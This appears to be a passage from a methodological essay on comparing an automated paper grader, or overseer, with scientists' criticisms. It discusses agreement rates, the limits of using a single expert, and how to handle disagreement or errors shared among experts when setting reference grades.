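| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% | 48% |

The two middle percentages are averages over papers, and the last column pools all the criticisms. The grader captured most of the major weaknesses but only about half of what the scientists said about quality and impact. The agreement intervals are wide (68% to 91% for weaknesses and 54% to 83% for quality).

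Some disagreements were about qualities that are hard to capture in a rubric. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story. Another found that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The grader praised the same passages for their substantial comparisons with other methods.

Even the perfect agreement on the first question is weak evidence. The scientists set the rubric's conditions, so the comparison partly tests whether the grader applied the scientists' standard. The grader also found that none of the 135 papers fully met its scientist's conditions, so the two may have agreed mainly because both rejected nearly everything. Because the comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, it can't reveal a flaw that both the scientist and the grader missed.

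Only one scientist judged each paper, so the study can't show how often another expert would have disagreed. Such disagreements may be frequent, as they were among the experts in *The Alien Space of Science*. Averaging the grades is reasonable when experts differ by chance. But suppose three experts grade a report 3, 3 and 1, and the third gave a 1 because they concluded that a table was invented. If the third expert is right, both the average of 2.3 and the majority grade of 3 are wrong. The experimenter should ask the experts for their reasons and check this kind of claim before setting the reference grade.

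When experts disagree about whether a paper's question is interesting, checking can't settle the dispute, but the experimenter can keep their grades separate and compare the overseer with each expert. If two experts give the same grade to 60% of the reports, and the overseer matches each of them on about 58%, the overseer agrees with each expert almost as often as they agree with each other. A single reference grade would make the overseer seem wrong on about 40% of the reports. Kohli raises the same problem for items on which many people disagreed, where the majority's answer may be only the most popular one.

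Experts who agree may also share an error, particularly if they learned the same methods from the same people. If a whole field accepts a faulty statistical test, a report that uses the test will get high reference grades, and an overseer from another field who correctly objects will be scored as less accurate. Choosing experts from different fields makes this less likely. So does rerunning the report's analysis where the data allow it, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
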